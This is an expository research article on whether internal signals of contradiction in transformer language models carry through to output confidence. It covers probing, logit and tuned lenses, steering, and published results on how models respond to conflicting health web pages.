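# Whether internal signs of inconsistency in a transformer reach its output probabilities

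## Internal conflict signals, output confidence and how the link is tested

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes in a text and returns a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. People use these models to answer questions from documents, which can contradict each other, themselves, or what the model learned in training. A contradiction in the text may leave a trace in the numbers the network computes on the way to its answer, but that trace may not lower the answer's probability. The network has many layers, and its output is computed only from the result of the last one. If the trace fades before then, or the network doesn't use it, the answer looks as confident as one based on a document without contradictions.

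This question draws on two fields of research. Uncertainty quantification estimates how much to trust an individual answer, mostly from the model's outputs, while mechanistic interpretability studies the computations inside the model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the methods of mechanistic interpretability at length. *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines propagation as the passage of an uncertainty signal from one place of use to the next, and distinguishes it from estimating the signal, correcting its size, or explaining it to a person. Under this definition, reading a signal at layer 20 is estimation, and a study of propagation has to follow the signal to layer 21 and beyond.

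### From the document to the answer

Suppose a museum leaflet has "Open every day" at the top and "Closed on Mondays" in small print at the bottom. A user pastes it into a prompt and asks whether the museum is open on Mondays, yes or no.

The software first cuts leaflet and question into tokens, which are words or word fragments from a fixed vocabulary, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each. In the largest version of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, the vocabulary has 50,257 entries and each vector has 1,600 numbers, as the blogger nostalgebraist explains in *interpreting GPT* (2020). The vector that the model holds for a token after a given layer is that token's hidden state. Write h(0) for the vector at the start and h(ℓ) for the hidden state after layer ℓ. Every layer has an attention block and a feed-forward block (MLP, for multi-layer perceptron), and Barez and colleagues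 write their work as two additions:

h′(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attn(h(ℓ−1))

h(ℓ) = h′(ℓ) + MLP(h′(ℓ))

Each block reads the current vector and adds to it. The running sum is the residual stream, and after the last layer L it equals h(0) plus everything the blocks added. A pattern that one block adds therefore stays in the stream unless a later block cancels it. It may still not influence the answer, because later additions can be much larger and later blocks may not respond to it.

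Attention moves information between tokens. Each block runs several attention heads in parallel, and each head multiplies the hidden states by three trained matrices to get a query, a key and a value for every token. The head scores one token's query against the keys of other tokens by taking their dot product and dividing it by the square root of the head's dimension. It then turns the scores into weights that sum to one and uses them to compute a weighted sum of the values, which another matrix maps back into the residual stream. This sum can combine two contradictory passages into a vector that contains no sign that they disagree.

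In models that generate text, a token can draw only on the tokens before it, so the hidden states for "Open every day" cannot hold any sign of a conflict with the small print that follows. A conflict signal can first form at the small print, once attention has brought in the opening line. The answer comes from the hidden state of the last token of the prompt, so a signal from the small print can affect the answer only if it reaches that token and persists through the layers.

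The feed-forward block handles each token separately. It maps the token's vector h to a much wider space, applies a nonlinear function σ and maps the result back: W2·σ(W1·h + b1) + b2. Barez and colleagues describe these blocks as a frequent site of factual recall. Stored knowledge (what the model learned in training and can use without a document) therefore probably enters the computation there.

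After the last layer the model normalises the final vector, a rescaling that can by itself make the answer more or less confident. It then multiplies the vector by the unembedding matrix U, which has one row for each vocabulary entry, and so obtains a score, or logit, z(v) for every possible next token v. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities:

p(v) = exp(z(v)) / Σ exp(z(u)), with the sum over all tokens u in the vocabulary.

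This list of probabilities is the output distribution.

### Measuring confidence

Entropy sums up how spread out the distribution is:

H = −Σ p(v)·log p(v)

It is zero when one token has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads. The answer margin compares two candidates only: log p(Yes) − log p(No). Because both probabilities share the same softmax denominator, the margin equals the difference of the two logits, z(Yes) − z(No). With natural logarithms, the museum question could come out in any of these ways:

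| p(Yes) | p(No) | p of one other token | Entropy | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.33 | 2.20 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.86 | 2.20 |

In the last row, half of the probability has moved to another opening word, perhaps "According", that might begin a longer reply. Entropy is more than double its value in the first row, but the margin is unchanged because Yes is still nine times as likely as No. An experiment that reports only one of the two measures can miss a change in the other. Near the top of its range, probability responds little to changes in the margin. When the margin between two answers falls from 7 to 5, the probability of the favourite drops only from 0.999 to 0.993, whereas a fall from 2 to 0 takes it from 0.88 to 0.50.

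The probability of a longer answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it shrinks with length and depends on wording, and many different sentences express the same conclusion. Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *U-Space*, give this as the reason sequence probability is a poor measure of reliability. They also separate first-order uncertainty, which shows in the output probabilities, from second-order uncertainty, which the model can put into words. The confidence a model writes in its reply ("I am 90 per cent sure") is therefore a different quantity from the probability of the reply's tokens, and the two can disagree.

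A model is well calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right, so about 80 per cent of the answers to which it gives probability 0.8 should be correct. Expected calibration error is measured by grouping answers into bins by confidence, finding the gap between average confidence and the share correct in each bin, and averaging the gaps weighted by the number of answers in each bin. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, with 0.5 equal to guessing. A model can have an excellent AUROC and still be badly calibrated, or the reverse. Suppose it gives 0.99 to every right answer and 0.98 to every wrong one, and half of its answers are wrong. Its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 1, although no user would notice the difference between 0.99 and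 0.98, and its average confidence exceeds its accuracy by 0.485.

### Ignorance, several good answers, and contradiction

A model may split its probability evenly between two answers for several reasons. It may not know the answer, because the leaflet omits the opening hours and the model never saw them in training. The question may also have more than one good answer. Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, give the example of asking for one of the two main factions in the English Civil War. A model that knows both will divide its probability between them, and either reply is correct. They also treat ambiguous questions as a source of uncertainty, such as "Is it open?" when the user hasn't said which museum they mean. A model that doesn't know the answer should abstain or look it up, and one given an ambiguous question should ask the user to clarify. When there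 are several good answers, the model can simply give one. A single confidence score doesn't show which of these responses is appropriate.

The usual terms for this come from statistics. *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) defines epistemic uncertainty as a lack of knowledge and aleatoric uncertainty as variability inherent in the task or data, such as when several phrasings are equally correct. A spread-out output distribution can reflect both at once, according to the survey *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2025).

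Neither term fits contradictory input well. The model has two conflicting statements about Mondays rather than too little information, and the question has only one right answer, since on any given Monday the doors are either open or shut. The same is true when the input contradicts stored knowledge, as when a leaflet puts the Louvre in Lyon. Braun and colleagues therefore list conflicting evidence as a separate category from ambiguity and missing information. *Visualizing Uncertainty* (2026) makes a similar distinction for image classifiers. Vacuity measures a lack of evidence, and dissonance measures evidence for different classes, such as a picture with strong features of both cat and dog. A judge might be at fifty-fifty either because two witnesses know nothing or because they contradict each other, and would proceed differently in each case.

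This distinction also limits what an experiment can show. A method that spots wrong answers or unanswerable questions detects ignorance, and even if it does so very well, that is no evidence that it would detect a contradiction.

A contradiction should lower a model's confidence when the text gives no way to tell which statement is right. If a thousand leaflets like the museum's each contain such a contradiction on a yes-or-no question, and the opening line and the small print are equally reliable, a model that always follows the opening line will be right about half the time. If it gives those answers a probability of 0.95, its confidence exceeds its accuracy by about 0.45. Reading more skilfully cannot close that gap, because the leaflets do not contain the information needed to settle the question.

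A high probability for one answer can be right even when the sources conflict. The small print may carry a later date, or the user may have asked for an answer from the leaflet alone, even where it contradicts common knowledge. An unchanged probability therefore does not prove a fault. A warning about the conflict would still be useful, because the reader may know something about the sources that the model does not. It would also point to a different next step than a warning about insufficient evidence. *What Drives LLM Self-Reflection?* (2026), a study of forecasts of armed conflict, uses a fixed rule that assigns each type of uncertainty its own remedy. Insufficient evidence leads to a wider search, and conflicting sources lead to a source-by-source comparison.

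### Present, reflected, used

Here, a conflict signal is a pattern in the hidden states that separates contradictory inputs from matched consistent ones. Three tests check whether the signal exists and whether it reaches the output. The signal is present if a probe, a small classifier, can detect from the hidden states whether the input contradicts itself. It is reflected if the output probabilities change with it, with higher entropy or a smaller margin where the signal is strong. It is used if changing the signal inside the network, while keeping the text the same, changes the output.

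A toy model shows why presence implies neither of the others. Suppose the final hidden state has two numbers, a and c, and the unembedding computes z(Yes) = a and z(No) = −a. If a is 1.1, the margin is 2.2 and Yes gets a probability of 0.90. Now suppose c is 0 for every consistent leaflet and 5 for every contradictory one. A probe that reads c detects contradictions without error, yet the probability of Yes is 0.90 in both groups, and changing c has no effect on it. In real networks, final normalisation, which the toy model omits, couples the two numbers, because a larger c lengthens the vector and the rescaling then shrinks a. But a layer in a real network can still hold information that nothing after it turns into logits.

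A probe's accuracy describes a model's hidden states but leaves open whether the model relies on them. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, attributes this to how researchers build probes. They train the model first, for its own task, and then train the probe separately on the model's hidden states. *Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax* (2022) distinguishes correlational probes, which test whether a property is present, from causal probes, which test how the model uses it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) warns that researchers can train a successful probe on hidden states that have no causal connection to the output. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) applies the distinction to individual features, separating those that both the probe and the model's output depend on from those that only the probe depends on.

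Output probabilities can reflect a conflict signal that the network does not use to compute them. The probability of Yes will probably be lower for the contradictory leaflet than for a consistent one whose small print reads "Open on Mondays", if only because the contradictory small print counts as evidence for No. The network can produce this lower probability by weighing the two statements, without registering that they are incompatible. A probe might still find a clear conflict signal, and the signal and the probability would vary together across many leaflets because the same sentence causes both. Testing whether the signal itself affects the probability requires intervening on the signal.

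The reverse is also possible in principle. A push along the conflict direction may change the output only when it is ten times stronger than anything an actual leaflet produces. The output is then sensitive to the direction, but ordinary contradictions produce too small a shift along it to matter. Studies of whether the model uses the direction should therefore report the size of the push alongside the size of the effect.

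### Probes, lenses and steering

A linear probe for conflict computes a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state and squeezes it into a probability:

p(conflict) = σ(w·h(ℓ) + b)

Here σ is the logistic function, and training on labelled examples sets the weights w and the constant b. Researchers usually train one probe per layer and test it on inputs it has not seen, which shows how accuracy or AUROC changes from layer to layer.

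A probe can reach high accuracy without detecting contradiction. If contradictory leaflets are longer than consistent ones, or contain more words like "closed" and "not", a probe can succeed on length or vocabulary alone. A flexible probe may also memorize the labels. A common check is to train a second probe on randomly assigned labels and subtract its accuracy from that of the real one. The difference is the real probe's selectivity. Belinkov notes that this control suits properties of single words and that its extension to whole sentences is less clear. Contradiction is a property of at least two statements, so for conflict probes it is better to match the inputs carefully. Low accuracy is also weak evidence that the information is missing, since it may be there in a form that a weighted sum cannot extract.

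The logit lens needs no training. It takes a hidden state from the middle of the network and treats it as if it were the last:

LogitLens(h(ℓ)) = U·norm(h(ℓ))

A softmax then gives the next-token distribution that the model would produce if all later layers added nothing. Repeating this at every layer yields a trajectory that shows the depth at which Yes overtakes No. Nostalgebraist introduced the method in *interpreting GPT* and cautioned that it extracts only part of the information in a hidden state. This limitation is serious here because "these two statements clash" is not a candidate for the next word after a yes-or-no question, so a conflict signal could be present in the hidden state without raising any token's score.

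The logit lens also has technical faults, described in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023). Layers differ in how they encode the same feature, so the unembedding, which fits the last layer, may decode earlier ones incorrectly. In some models, the lens's top prediction at most layers is often just the input token. The lens also systematically favours certain vocabulary entries, so part of the apparent change in prediction from layer to layer comes from the lens itself.

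Their remedy, the tuned lens, inserts a trained correction for each layer, a matrix A(ℓ) and a vector b(ℓ):

TunedLens(h(ℓ)) = LogitLens(A(ℓ)·h(ℓ) + b(ℓ))

Training adjusts A(ℓ) and b(ℓ) to minimize the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's final distribution p and the lens's distribution q, Σ p(v)·log(p(v)/q(v)), which is zero when the two are identical. This gives a much better prediction of the output from the middle of the network, but training optimizes only for that prediction. A conflict signal that later layers ignore does not improve the prediction, so the correction is not trained to preserve it. Barez and colleagues add that the tuned lens can obscure intermediate steps by making early layers resemble the final answer. The tuned lens is suited to finding when the answer's probability takes shape, but a flat entropy curve under it is weak evidence about whether a conflict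 signal is present. Barez and colleagues also describe a newer Jacobian lens, which replaces the trained correction with an average estimate of how small changes at one layer move the final hidden states.

Probes and lenses only read. Steering intervenes, by adding a vector v to the hidden state while the model runs:

h̃(ℓ) = h(ℓ) + α·v

The number α sets the strength. A usual choice for v is the average hidden state over contradictory inputs minus the average over consistent ones, and another is the weight vector w of a trained probe. If the museum's consistent leaflet produces a higher entropy once the conflict vector is in place, the direction has a causal effect on the output. One can also go the other way and delete the signal from a contradictory input, by subtracting the part of the hidden state that lies along w:

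h̃(ℓ) = h(ℓ) − (w·h(ℓ) / ‖w‖²)·w

A third variant, activation patching, copies that part from a run on one input into a run on another, so the new values stay within the range the model produces on its own.

Steering results are easy to overinterpret. A large enough push in almost any direction will disturb a network, so a rise in entropy may reflect damage rather than doubt. Researchers can check for this by steering with random vectors of the same length. The chosen direction may also carry other content, such as a general tendency towards negative answers, and a vector that works on one kind of question can fail on another, a brittleness that Barez and colleagues count among the method's main limits. Deletion, by contrast, can miss a real dependence. If the output stays the same after the researcher removes the signal, the model may still rely on that information, because a transformer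 can hold copies of it in other directions or pass it along by another route.

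## Two documents that contradict each other: what happens to the answer's probability

The most direct test is to give a model two documents that disagree and see whether its confidence falls. Han, Lan and Kilicoglu (2026), in *When Evidence Conflicts*, did this with pairs of web pages that support opposite answers to the same health question. In one pair, the correct page has a warning that vape pens may raise the risk of serious illness, including the condition nicknamed "popcorn lung". On the incorrect page, the writer claims that vaping is not harmful at all. The experiment tests only whether the output probabilities reflect a contradiction.

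### Five versions of each question

The questions come from HealthContradict, a benchmark that Boya Zhang and colleagues published in 2026. Each of its 920 yes/no questions has a known answer, one web page that supports that answer and one that contradicts it. The pages contain ordinary consumer health writing, and assessors at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology had labelled them for an earlier series of search-engine tests.

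Han and colleagues asked each model every question under five conditions: with no document, with only the correct page, with only the incorrect page, with both pages and the correct one first, and with both pages and the incorrect one first. They tested six open-weight models with 4 to 14 billion parameters: Llama-3.1-8B, the medically adapted Meditron3-8B, Phi-4, and three Qwen models. They took the logits of YES and NO as the next token, without having the models write out answers, and applied the softmax to those two alone. Confidence is the larger of the two resulting probabilities. They computed the margin in favour of whichever answer the model prefers, so it is never negative and does not change when a model moves from a firm NO to an equally firm YES. Neither measure captures probability that shifts to the start of a hedged reply such as "It depends".

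The averages over the six models were as follows, with AUROC showing how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

| Documents in the prompt | Accuracy | Expected calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.824 | 0.151 | 0.665 |
| Correct only | 0.916 | 0.057 | 0.813 |
| Incorrect only | 0.425 | 0.456 | 0.477 |
| Both, correct first | 0.825 | 0.084 | 0.754 |
| Both, incorrect first | 0.714 | 0.168 | 0.654 |

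A single incorrect page cuts the models' accuracy to about half of what they achieve without any document, but barely lowers their confidence. The shifts that Han and colleagues report between conditions imply that accuracy is 0.491 lower with the incorrect page than with the correct one, while average confidence is only 0.054 lower. Part of this gap comes from the scoring, because the prompts ask for an answer based on the "given contextual knowledge". A model that repeats the incorrect page is therefore following its instructions, but the benchmark counts its answer as an error. When the prompt contains both pages, the instruction no longer determines which answer to give, so a drop in confidence would be easier to justify.

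### The same two pages in the other order

Reversing the order of the two pages changed 18.6% of answers on average, ranging from 11.4% for Qwen3.5-9B to 25.2% for Phi-4. All six models were more accurate when the correct page came first, by an average of 11.1 percentage points. The gap for Qwen3.5-9B was only 2.1 points, which could be due to chance.

On average, models answer about 15% of questions correctly only when the correct page comes first. Since there are only two possible answers, they must be giving the first page's answer in both orders. On about 4% of questions, they give the second page's answer in both orders. For Llama-3.1-8B the shares are 17% and 8%. The first page therefore has an advantage, but on most questions the order doesn't change the answer.

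Whenever swapping the order of the documents changes the answer, the model is right in one order and wrong in the other, so a confidence near 0.5 would match its accuracy on those questions. In an example from Han and colleagues, Qwen3-8B's confidence was far from 0.5 in both orders. Asked whether exercise can lower cholesterol, it gave YES a probability of 1.000, to three decimals, with the correct page first and 0.000 with the incorrect page first, with margins of 9.44 and 14.00. The order effect is clear, but the contradiction is less so, because a careful reader could accept both the correct page's claim that workouts raise HDL cholesterol and reduce triglycerides and the incorrect page's claim that exercise doesn't "directly" lower cholesterol.

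### When a contradiction raises certainty

The central result is the change in margin when a second, opposing page is added to the first. The table gives the average change for each model, along with the model's accuracy without documents.

| Model | Accuracy, no document | Incorrect only → both, correct first | Incorrect only → both, incorrect first | Correct only → both, correct first | Correct only → both, incorrect first |
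|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.763 | −0.31 | −0.50 | −1.23 | −1.43 |
| Meditron3-8B | 0.834 | 0.00 | −0.15 | −0.65 | −0.79 |
| Phi-4 | 0.818 | +0.91 | −1.27 | −3.84 | −6.01 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.803 | +2.11 | −0.48 | −4.86 | −7.45 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.855 | +3.95 | +0.70 | −2.54 | −5.79 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.872 | +0.23 | +0.22 | −1.26 | −1.27 |
| Mean | 0.824 | +1.15 | −0.25 | −2.40 | −3.79 |

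Adding the incorrect page to the correct one lowers certainty in every model, whichever comes first. Adding the correct page before the incorrect one raises certainty in four of the six models, even though the two pages disagree. Han and colleagues conclude that uncertainty often depends on which document dominates the answer rather than on the contradiction itself.

The averages support the second half of that conclusion. The margin is about 3.5 higher with the correct page alone than with the incorrect page alone, and the mixed prompt with the correct page first lies between them. If contradiction by itself lowered confidence, both mixed prompts should have smaller margins than either page alone. With the incorrect page first, the average margin is smaller than both, but only 0.25 below the lower one. Llama-3.1-8B is the only model whose margin drops clearly below both single-page values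 in either order.

The first page's dominance alone doesn't explain why certainty rises. If the model relied only on the first page, it should end up about as certain as it is when given that page alone. But that wouldn't explain why a correct page alone makes the model so much more certain than an incorrect one does.

Without any document, the models answer correctly 82.4% of the time, so the correct page usually agrees with what they learned in training and the incorrect page usually contradicts it. A prompt with only the incorrect page therefore already creates a conflict between the page and the model's stored knowledge. Adding the correct page gives the model a second source for the stored answer.

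Earlier evidence for this came from the answers that models choose. *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested eight models, including ChatGPT and GPT-4, with documents written to contradict the models' stored answers. The models often accepted such a document when it was coherent and the only one provided. When a second document supported the stored answer, they tended to keep that answer. The study recorded only which answer a model picked, so it doesn't show how confident the model was.

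A toy calculation shows that stored knowledge and page order can together produce the pattern in the table, even if the model does not detect the conflict. Stored knowledge adds 3 to the evidence for the true answer. A correct page adds 5 if it is first or alone and 4 if it is second, and an incorrect page subtracts the same amount.

| Documents | Sum | Certainty (size of the sum) |
|---|---|---|
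| Correct only | 3 + 5 = 8 | 8 |
| Incorrect only | 3 − 5 = −2 | 2 |
| Both, correct first | 3 + 5 − 4 = 4 | 4 |
| Both, incorrect first | 3 − 5 + 4 = 2 | 2 |

Certainty is 8 with the correct page alone and 2 with the incorrect page alone. With both pages, it is 4 if the correct page comes first and 2 if it comes second. The average changes in margin rank the same way. If the contribution of stored knowledge is set to zero, the two pages are equally convincing on their own, and adding an opposing page always lowers certainty. Weighting first and second place equally removes the order effect. Stored knowledge can therefore explain the rise from 2 to 4 when the correct page is added, but the order effect needs another explanation, probably a difference in how attention weights the two pages.

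The comparison across models only partly supports this explanation. Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3-8B have the highest accuracy without documents, and they are the only two whose margin rises in both orders. Llama-3.1-8B has the lowest accuracy, and its margin falls in both. Two models in between do not fit the trend. Meditron3-8B is more accurate without documents than Qwen3-4B but gains nothing from the correct page, while Qwen3-4B gains 2.11. The correct pages may also be more explicit or better written, which would have the same effect as stored knowledge. Testing only the questions that a model gets wrong without a document could separate these explanations. If stored knowledge is the cause, the pattern should reverse on those questions, because that knowledge would support the incorrect page. Han and colleagues do not report results for those questions separately.

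Which model reacts more also depends on whether the change is measured in margin or probability. When the incorrect page joins the correct one and comes first, Qwen3-4B loses 7.45 from its margin but only 0.017 from its confidence, because its margins are already so large. Qwen3.5-9B loses 1.27 from its margin and 0.107 from its confidence. A user would notice only the drop in Qwen3.5-9B's confidence, and that drop affects calibration. With the incorrect page first, the expected calibration error is 0.249 for Qwen3-4B, 0.035 for Qwen3.5-9B and 0.022 for Meditron3-8B. So in two of the six models, confidence under contradictory documents is close to actual accuracy. That could happen simply because evenly balanced evidence produces a small margin, as in the toy calculation.

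### An abstention score that has to be told what went wrong

If a system's confidence predicts its errors, it can improve its accuracy by answering only the questions it is most confident about. Han and colleagues tested this by keeping only the 75%, 50% or 25% of answers with the highest confidence. With only the incorrect page in the prompt, this lowered accuracy by 1.2, 0.9 and 2.1 points respectively, compared with answering every question. With both pages in the prompt and the incorrect one first, it raised accuracy by 5.9, 7.6 and 9.7 points.

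They then built what they call a conflict-aware score:

s(x) = (1 − α)·c(x) − α·r(x)

Here c(x) is the model's confidence in its answer to question x, and r(x) is the estimated probability that the answer is confidently wrong, meaning wrong with a confidence above 0.7. The weight α is 0.5 in the main experiments. An answer with confidence 0.95 and an estimated risk of 0.8 scores 0.075, while one with confidence 0.75 and an estimated risk of 0.1 scores 0.325, so the system would give the less confident answer first. The risk estimate comes from a logistic regression whose inputs are the confidence, entropy, margin, and numerical representations of the question and the documents. The researchers trained it on 80% of the questions and tested it on the rest.

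| Share of questions the system should answer | Gain over confidence alone, incorrect page only | Gain over confidence alone, both pages, incorrect first |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 7.2 points | 3.6 points |
| 50% | 20.4 points | 10.4 points |
| 25% | 33.4 points | 14.4 points |

These gains are large, but the comparison at the strictest level is uneven. The thresholds were set on the training questions with a target of answering 25%. On the test questions, the confidence-only method answered about 40% in both conditions, compared with 22% and 25% for the new score. With only the incorrect page, Qwen3-4B answered 78% of the questions at all three targets under the confidence-only method, presumably because so many of its confidence values were tied near 1. Some of the new score's advantage with both pages therefore comes from answering fewer questions. This matters less with the incorrect page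 alone, where confidence hardly separates right answers from wrong ones at any level.

The risk estimate worked when the researchers trained it on actual errors from the same condition in which they used it. These detectors identified errors with an AUROC of 0.718 for the incorrect page alone and 0.725 for both pages with the incorrect one first. The researchers also trained a detector on drops in confidence, counting a question as risky if the model's confidence was more than 0.3 lower than with the correct page alone. Its AUROCs were 0.460 and 0.581, worse than those of raw confidence (0.478 and 0.655). A drop in confidence is a poor label because many of the worst errors occur without one. The researchers did not test whether a detector trained on actual errors in one condition would work in another.

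There is good reason to doubt that the score would work as well if some pages were correct. When every page is incorrect, every error is an answer that matches the page. A detector can do well there by learning to predict when answers will match the page, but the same rule would flag right answers when the page is correct. A user doesn't know whether a retrieved page is correct, or which of two pages is reliable. Despite its name, the score estimates the risk of a confident error and does not test whether two documents contradict each other. It also uses no hidden states, so its success doesn't show that the models carry an internal signal of conflict.

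### The baseline decides whether confidence rose or fell

*From Evidence to Belief* (Kim, Kim and Thorne, 2025) seems at first to show that contradictory evidence raises a model's confidence. The researchers gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o questions from two general-knowledge sets, SciQ and TriviaQA, and from GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. Some prompts included only true evidence, while others included true sentences along with negated versions of half of them. The researchers measured both the probability of the answer's tokens and the confidence the models stated in their replies.

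| Model and questions | Token probability: no evidence / true / mixed | Stated confidence: no evidence / true / mixed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, SciQ | 0.671 / 0.781 / 0.764 | 0.851 / 0.943 / 0.945 |
| GPT-3.5, TriviaQA | 0.834 / 0.864 / 0.849 | 0.827 / 0.922 / 0.925 |
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 0.218 / 0.932 / 0.801 | 0.740 / 0.998 / 0.949 |
| GPT-4o, SciQ | 0.621 / 0.799 / 0.813 | 0.925 / 0.986 / 0.977 |
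| GPT-4o, TriviaQA | 0.837 / 0.916 / 0.910 | 0.915 / 0.933 / 0.926 |
| GPT-4o, GSM8K | 0.354 / 0.865 / 0.842 | 0.924 / 0.991 / 0.957 |

Mixed evidence raised both stated confidence and token probability in all six rows, compared with no evidence. The rise was statistically significant for stated confidence (p = 0.035) but just short of significant for token probability (p = 0.056). Kim and colleagues conclude that the models treat contradictory evidence much like true evidence.

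Compared with true evidence, however, the mixture lowered token probability in five of six rows and stated confidence in four, though mostly by little. This agrees with Han and colleagues, who found that adding an incorrect page to a correct one reduces certainty. Whether a contradiction appears to raise or lower confidence thus depends on the baseline. A prompt without evidence also holds less information than a mixed one, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of conflict. True sentences outnumbered false ones two to one in the mixture, and GPT-3.5's accuracy on SciQ rose from 0.676 to 0.837 in the token-probability runs, so higher confidence was justified. In a further SciQ test of stated confidence, Kim and colleagues increased the number of false sentences until it equalled the number of true ones, and neither confidence nor accuracy changed much. Equal numbers of true and false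 sentences evidently don't balance the evidence for a model that may already know the answer.

### Confident errors from one misleading passage

*Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* (Zhou, Medina and Chawla, 2026) examines conflicts between a single passage and a model's stored knowledge. The researchers had GPT-4.1 mini write plausible but misleading passages for questions from HotpotQA and Natural Questions, two datasets that include supporting text. They sampled 15 answers per question from each of three models (Fanar1-9b, Gemma3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B). They then selected the questions that a model answered mostly right without a passage and mostly wrong with the misleading one. On these questions, the passage overrode knowledge that the model had demonstrated, yet the estimated uncertainty stayed low and its distribution became narrower in all three models.

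Their measure comes from output logits, but it is neither entropy nor probability. For the K tokens with the highest logits a(1) to a(K), it is:

EU = K / Σ (a(k) + 1)

The measure treats large logits as strong evidence and gives them low uncertainty. Two tokens with logits of 20 and 18 have an uncertainty of 2/40, or 0.05, and two with logits of 10 and 8 have 2/20, or 0.10. The softmax depends only on differences between logits, so the ratio of the two tokens' probabilities is the same in both cases. The measure can therefore fall without the answer becoming more probable. Zhou and colleagues also averaged it over only the tokens with the lowest uncertainty in each answer, which leaves out the tokens where uncertainty would be most visible. Their prompt told the models to answer strictly from the supplied source. The result shows that a misleading passage can replace a known answer without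 raising this particular measure, but much of this effect may come from the instruction to use only the source.

### Entropy that moves in both directions

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Accommodate Knowledge Conflicts in Retrieval-augmented LLMs*, argue that uncertainty peaks when conflicting and supplementary information have nearly equal influence. Their theory concerns the conditional entropy of a response, which would be a property of the output distribution, but their experiments compute entropy from the shares of correct, incorrect and abandoned answers across a whole dataset. By this measure, a model that gives every answer with probability 0.99 and is right half the time would have the highest possible entropy for two outcomes. The result is evidence about how consistently a model answers right or wrong, but it doesn't show that balanced conflicts make individual answers less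 certain.

Qi and Lerman (2026), in *Confident but Conflicted*, measured both token probabilities and stated confidence on the same answers. They had models rate 12 health claims on a seven-point scale from "Strongly Agree" to "Strongly Disagree". They then showed each model its own rating and reasoning, followed by a counter-claim it had written on request. The prompt attributed the counter-claim to one of four sources, from an anonymous Reddit user to the World Health Organization, and to one of four grades of evidence, from a pilot study of 24 people to a replicated randomized trial. For Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.3-70B, they computed the entropy over the seven ratings and scaled it to run from 0 to 1.

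The counter-evidence raised the entropy of a model's rating on some claims and lowered it, making the rating firmer, on others. For Qwen, entropy fell from 0.68 to 0.46 on a claim about glasses that block blue light and from 0.65 to 0.43 on one about ice baths after exercise. For Llama, it rose from near zero to between 0.18 and 0.34 on claims about genetically modified food, the ketogenic diet and ice baths, but fell from 0.56 to 0.33 on one about stretching. The two models therefore moved in opposite directions on ice baths.

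Qi and Lerman also tested whether these measures were related to how far a model changed its rating. They divided each shift in rating by the product of the source level and the evidence level, so that shifts caused by weak evidence counted for more. In Llama, the size of the change in entropy had a correlation of 0.19 with the size of this adjusted shift, which accounts for less than 4% of its variance. In Qwen, the correlation was 0.12 and not significant, although it rose to 0.33 when calculated from ranks instead of raw values. The gap between a model's stated confidence and the certainty implied by its token probabilities had a correlation of 0.18 with the shifts in Qwen, but only 0.04 in Llama.

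Both sides of the entropy comparison ignore direction, so even a strong correlation would not have shown that models become less certain when evidence contradicts them. The direction of the shifts is also hard to tell from the paper. The main text describes systematic persuasion on the overstated and absolutist claims, but the appendix describes some of the same results as "backfire", a move away from the counter-claim. The entropy values also depend on how the researchers extracted the ratings from the tokens. The researchers report a floor of about 0.35 for both models, which is hard to reconcile with Llama's starting values near zero.

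## How attention combines conflicting inputs and how uncertainty can be tracked through it

An attention head outputs a weighted average of the value vectors it reads, so two statements whose vectors cancel out can produce the same result as two statements irrelevant to the question.

### What an average leaves out

Suppose a single attention head at the last token of the museum prompt attends to two tokens from the leaflet. Each value vector is one number: +1 for evidence that the museum opens on Mondays, −1 for evidence that it doesn't, and 0 for text about something else. The head outputs m, the average of the values v(i) weighted by its attention a(i). The rest of the network multiplies m by five to get the difference between the logits of Yes and No. The disagreement among the inputs is their weighted variance, Σ a(i)·(v(i) − m)², which the head doesn't output.

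| Values | Weights | Average m | Logit difference | p(Yes) | Lost variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 and −1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 0 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| +1 and −1 | 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.6 | 3 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| +1 and +1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 5 | 0.99 | 0 |

The first two rows have the same m after the head averages its inputs, so a later layer cannot use m alone to distinguish a leaflet that contradicts itself from one that omits the opening hours. The result in the third row also hides the disagreement, because two tokens that both carry +0.6 would give the same 0.95. If the head always gives the larger weight to the first statement, reversing the order changes 0.95 to 0.05. This is one possible mechanism for the order effect that Han and colleagues found with contradictory web pages.

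### How the disagreement could survive

Averaging erases the disagreement in the example because each value is a single number. Real value vectors have many numbers, and one of them could record whether a token makes any claim about Mondays (1 if it does, 0 if not). The two contradictory tokens would then have the values (+1, 1) and (−1, 1), which average to (0, 1) under equal weights. Two irrelevant tokens would average to (0, 0), and two agreeing ones to (1, 1). A feed-forward block can subtract the absolute value of the first number from the second. The result is 1 for the equally weighted contradiction, 0.4 for the one weighted 0.8 to 0.2, and 0 for the irrelevant and agreeing pairs.

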